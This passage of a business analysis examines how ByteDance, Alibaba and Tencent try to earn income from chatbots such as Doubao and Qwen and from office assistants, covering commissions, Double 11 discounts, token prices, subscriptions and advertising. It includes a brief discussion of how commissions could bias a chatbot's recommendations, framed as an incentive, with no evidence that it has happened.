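For a 500-yuan room, ByteDance collects 60 yuan from the hotel if the guest books through Doubao and 40 yuan if the guest books through Douyin. If a Doubao guest would otherwise have booked through a competitor, the whole 60 yuan is new income. If the guest would otherwise have used Douyin, ByteDance gains only 20 yuan, and the hotel pays that much more for the same guest.

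Sales through Doubao were still small in the first half of 2026, at about 10 million yuan a day. Even if Doubao earned 12% of that, it would bring in only 1.2 million yuan a day. To cover its daily computing costs of 33 million yuan at the same rate, it would need orders worth 275 million yuan a day, more than 27 times its current sales. DoNews' *双十一，谁能靠AI获得大结果？* (2026) reported that hotel orders grew by more than 56% over the autumn holidays compared with the previous period, but Douyin gave no starting number.

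### Advertising and neutral advice

Douyin's advertisers would probably pay to appear in Doubao's answers, but ByteDance has so far not sold such placements, at least in local services. Liu Xing, Doubao's head of public relations, said in August that Doubao took no advertising fees for recommending hotels and that merchants could not pay to change their ranking, according to 每日经济新闻.

Doubao's users opened the app about 30 billion times in September. If computing still cost about 1 billion yuan a month, advertising alone would have to bring in about 33 yuan per thousand visits to cover it. If only one visit in ten included an advertisement, advertisers would have to pay about 330 yuan per thousand advertisements. Showing more advertisements would lower the price needed, but users who find them annoying can switch to another chatbot.

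A commission can also bias advice, even when nobody pays for a higher ranking. Suppose a traveler's best choice is a hotel that sells rooms only through a competitor's site. Doubao would earn nothing by recommending it, but would earn a 12% commission by recommending a slightly worse hotel on Douyin. It also earns nothing by advising someone not to buy. Because a chatbot offers only a few suggestions, the user may never learn of a better option.

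There is no evidence that ByteDance has adjusted Doubao's answers in this way. But consumer groups cited by ITBear believe most users do not know that ByteDance receives a share of the sale, and want the company to disclose this prominently beside the recommendation. Some platforms are testing a stricter approach, separating commercial suggestions from other information and letting users turn the commercial ones off.

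Disclosure would help users judge a recommendation, but it wouldn't remove the incentive. The consultant Li Chengdong told 每日经济新闻 that Alibaba's personalized recommendations had already damaged shoppers' trust and sent some of them to Pinduoduo, a marketplace known for low prices. A chatbot could lose more trust than a shopping site, because people also ask it about their health and their children's schooling.

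### The Double 11 shopping festival

In 2026 both Doubao and Qwen used Double 11, or Singles' Day, to get people to shop in a chat. The shopping festival is named after 11 November, but its promotions now start in October.

On 22 October, reporters from 每日经济新闻 looked up the same pack of kitchen paper towels, from the same shop, through Doubao and Douyin. It cost 27.9 yuan on Douyin and 17.43 yuan through Doubao, which offered a special 30% discount and a coupon.

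Doubao also showed Douyin's live shopping shows inside the chat. Someone who asked what to wear on a trip could open a show selling suitable clothes, swipe to another and place an order without leaving Doubao. In June, the same question had at first produced an answer with no products to buy.

ByteDance rewarded people for learning these functions. Users received coupons for comparing prices or checking an order through Doubao, according to 紫牛新闻's *豆包参与电商双11上线新功能，打通用户购物与商家经营链路* (2026). Tencent had used similar tasks in Yuanbao's New Year campaign, but Doubao's coupons were useful only to people who then bought goods.

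Merchants paid no fee to join. Their Douyin products appeared in Doubao automatically, and new tools showed them how many people had seen, bought and returned each item. The tools also showed which products people were asking for but few shops were selling.

By October, users could choose and pay for goods within Alibaba's Qwen app. In June, they still had to switch to Taobao to pay. Qwen could also view a user's shared screen while they browsed Taobao and comment on the price, reviews and return conditions.

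Whether any of this produced income depends on who paid for the discounts. The paper towels were 10.47 yuan cheaper through Doubao. If ByteDance charged the same 12% fee it charges hotels, it would have earned about 2.09 yuan on the sale, though fees on household goods may well be lower. ByteDance and merchants share the cost of Doubao's special discounts, according to 紫牛新闻, but the split is unknown. At a 12% fee, ByteDance would have lost money on the order if it had paid more than about a fifth of the price difference, even before computing costs.

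The buyer might otherwise have bought the same towels on Douyin at the higher price. In that case Doubao took a sale from another ByteDance app and reduced the profit on it. Zhuang Shuai, a retail consultant, described the strategy as using more entry points to generate more sales, but Li Chengdong thought the festival's results were still needed to tell whether AI creates demand or only redistributes existing customers.

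Overall sales showed little sign of new demand. Sales on the main e-commerce platforms rose by only 2.4% in the first round of promotions, to 1.03 trillion yuan, according to *第十八个“双11”* (程, 2026). This does not rule out some benefit from chatbots, because they handled only a small share of sales. Most of the large platforms did not publish their sales for 11 November itself. Xinhua's *AI深度赋能2026年“双十一”* (2026) cited people in the industry who said it would take longer to judge whether orders justified the cost of running the models.

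By August, 250 million people had tried shopping through Alibaba's Qwen, up from nearly 140 million at the end of February, according to DoNews. Alibaba did not report how many had bought a second time. It also earns merchant fees when these people shop on Taobao, so Qwen adds income only when it leads to a purchase they would not have made there.

For now, Doubao's discounts look more like a way to gain users than a profitable business. They are better targeted than cash red envelopes because they reward people for shopping through Doubao, which could later earn commissions. ByteDance will learn whether this has become a habit when Doubao's prices are no longer lower than Douyin's.

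### Selling models to businesses

Businesses already pay for AI, usually by the token. In March, ByteDance published a price of 46 yuan per million tokens for its video model, Seedance 2.0. That is nearly 30 times the average of about 1.6 yuan per million tokens that it seems to have earned from selling models in 2025. Seedance's price works out to about 1 yuan per second of video, or 60 yuan per minute, which a studio can compare with the cost of filming.

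ByteDance keeps most of its models closed, so businesses have to use them mainly through its cloud, as 董 explains. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek have released models that anyone can download and run, so customers who dislike ByteDance's prices can use those instead, at least for text and programming.

During Double 11, sellers also offered tokens to small businesses and individual creators like any other retail product. Sales of packages for large language models on JD.com rose more than tenfold from the previous period, according to 程, though neither JD.com nor Tmall published the amounts.

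This income does little to justify the New Year giveaways, because the people who received the gifts and the companies paying for ByteDance's models are largely different customers. Doubao may, however, make the models better known.

### Workplace assistants

In the summer of 2026, the companies turned to assistants for office work. Within 45 days in July and August, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance each combined several competing products into one, according to 虎嗅网. Alibaba built QwenWork around DingTalk, its workplace messaging app. ByteDance connected Doubao Work to Feishu, its messaging and document suite. Tencent expanded WorkBuddy from programming into general office tasks.

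An assistant that can read a company's files and calendars is more useful than one that cannot. It is also harder to replace, because a competitor would need the same connections and permissions. Employers can compare its price with the hours of work it saves, which is difficult with a chatbot that answers homework questions.

QuestMobile counted 193 million monthly users of office AI in October, 84% more than in July, according to 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026). The count includes computers and the web, so it is much larger than Xsignal's August figure of 21 million, which covered apps. The daily user and income figures in the next table come from the companies' November announcements, as reported by 晚点LatePost.

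| Assistant | Monthly users, October 2026 | Daily users | Income at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwenWork | 46.7 million | not given | not given |
| WorkBuddy | 36.7 million | more than 10 million | more than $500 million |
| Doubao Work | 19.3 million | more than 8 million | more than 2 billion yuan, from businesses |

QwenWork's lead in monthly users owes something to DingTalk, because QuestMobile also counts people who use the assistant inside that app.

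The income figures are not directly comparable. *Annual recurring revenue* is recent income from subscriptions and similar payments, projected over a year. 晚点LatePost found that Tencent based WorkBuddy's figure on its best seven days. If an ordinary week brings in 20% less, the figure would fall from $500 million to $400 million. ByteDance sells Doubao Work together with Feishu, which already had recurring revenue of more than 3 billion yuan in 2025, according to 钛媒体's *2027年，AI办公广告战才真正打响* (2026). Much of the new income may therefore come from existing Feishu customers upgrading.

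Even with those reservations, office users bring in far more per user than people who chat for free. WorkBuddy's income is roughly 345 yuan a year per daily user and Doubao Work's is about 250 yuan, compared with less than 2 yuan for the Doubao app before it had subscriptions. 蓝鲸新闻's *腾讯AI内部赛马，元宝为何输？* (2026) reported that WorkBuddy's revenue in the third quarter was more than five times that of the second.

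Office work also uses far more computing. An assistant completes a long task in many steps, and at each step it resends the record of the earlier ones to the model. These repeated records make up 95% of the tokens, according to 虎嗅网, which puts the computing cost of a heavy user at about 4,300 yuan a month. Individual plans cost 60 to 200 yuan. The companies are relying on most subscribers to use much less than they have paid for. If a light user pays 200 yuan and costs 100, the profit from 41 light users covers the loss on one heavy user.

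WorkBuddy handles more than 100 trillion tokens a day. Tencent earns about 9.5 million yuan a day from it, based on a yearly rate of $500 million, or roughly a tenth of a yuan per million tokens. That leaves very little to cover the cost of each answer, though WorkBuddy may not be losing money, because repeated text is cheaper to process than new text.

Salespeople described weak demand from businesses. One at Tencent Cloud had sold only 100 to 200 WorkBuddy subscriptions in eight months. At the list price of 198 yuan a month, 100 subscriptions bring in about 20,000 yuan a month, less than a salesperson's pay. A salesperson at Volcano Engine had sold no Doubao Work subscriptions since the official launch in August. (董 dates the product to June, when ByteDance introduced the office mode in Doubao's paid plans.) An Alibaba Cloud salesperson said most of their QwenWork customers were still trying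 it out.

WorkBuddy would need about 1.45 million seats at 198 yuan a month to earn $500 million a year. A salesperson who sells 200 seats in eight months adds almost nothing to that total. Much of the income therefore probably comes from individuals, resellers or charges for heavy use. Large companies may also buy later, since their approval and bidding procedures can take six months.

Tencent told investors that 60% of China's 100 largest companies were WorkBuddy customers. But someone in the industry told 晚点LatePost that suppliers may count a company as a customer if its staff have used a few AI features in a workplace app without paying.

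Some companies may build their own assistants. A carmaker that tried all three products found that programming its own assistant with AI was easier than expected, 钛媒体 reports. It would have had to connect a purchased assistant to its own systems anyway. In a February survey of 817 companies by the software firm Retool, 35% had replaced at least one subscription product with a tool of their own. Retool sells software for building such tools, so it has an interest in the result. Still, office assistants that make slides and search documents are among the easier products to copy.

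### Whether users still come before income

By the end of 2026, companies were paying much more attention to income than they had in February. Tencent shifted its priority from Yuanbao to WorkBuddy, which 蓝鲸新闻 attributes to Yuanbao's failure to show that its users could produce revenue. Yuanbao had also fallen to 37 million monthly users by September. ByteDance introduced subscriptions and commissions. For one group of Volcano Engine salespeople, selling models counted for 40% of their performance score, while selling seats for Doubao Work and similar products counted for only 10%.

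But the companies were willing to give up income to gain users. During Double 11, Alibaba sold 100,000 one-month QwenWork subscriptions in half an hour through the livestream host Li Jiaqi. It charged 0.01 yuan each instead of the normal 28, so it took in about 1,000 yuan for subscriptions with a list price of 2.8 million. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, had asked staff to get more individuals to use the product. Alibaba also offered a free month to everyone working in e-commerce in China.

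Alibaba had already undercut its own QwenWork in August, when the Qwen app introduced an office membership for 19 yuan a month. The membership included many of the same functions as QwenWork's individual plan, which was listed at 98 yuan.

In consumer chatbots, the companies still put user numbers ahead of income. Doubao's free version costs far more to run than the app was known to earn, and Alibaba's AI segment was still losing more than 10 billion yuan a quarter. In workplace AI, the companies pursue users and income together. The head of one company's office AI business told 晚点LatePost in August that success would mean that nearly all of China's 2,000 largest companies had bought an AI office product from some supplier, and that one supplier was taking more than half the revenue.

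The three companies plan to spend more than 1 billion yuan on advertising their workplace assistants in the first half of 2027. Alibaba has set aside about 400 million yuan for QwenWork, and ByteDance has set aside a similar amount for Doubao Work. WorkBuddy and Doubao Work together bring in about 2.7 billion yuan in six months at their announced rates, so the advertising is large but not wildly out of proportion to sales. 钛媒体 argues that the figures to watch are the share of companies that pay after a trial and the share that renew. QwenWork and Doubao Work officially launched in August 2026, so their first annual contracts will not be due for renewal until August 2027.

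The advertising period includes the next Lunar New Year, on 6 February 2027. None of the four companies appears to have announced a giveaway for it yet. In 2026 the first announcements came about three weeks before Lunar New Year's Eve, so the lack of announcements in early December is weak evidence about their plans.

The state broadcaster has appointed Yu Lei to direct its New Year gala for the fifth year in a row, according to IT之家's *2027 羊年央视春晚总导演公布，于蕾连续第五年扛起重任* (2026), but it is unclear whether ByteDance will again be the gala's AI partner. 中财网's *AI春晚启动叠加小豆APP上线 传媒板块迎双催化* (2026) reported in late November that the organizers of an AI Spring Festival gala were collecting sketches, opera and short animated dramas made with AI. ByteDance had just released Xiaodou, a personal assistant that gathers information from different apps, which gives it another product to promote over the holiday.
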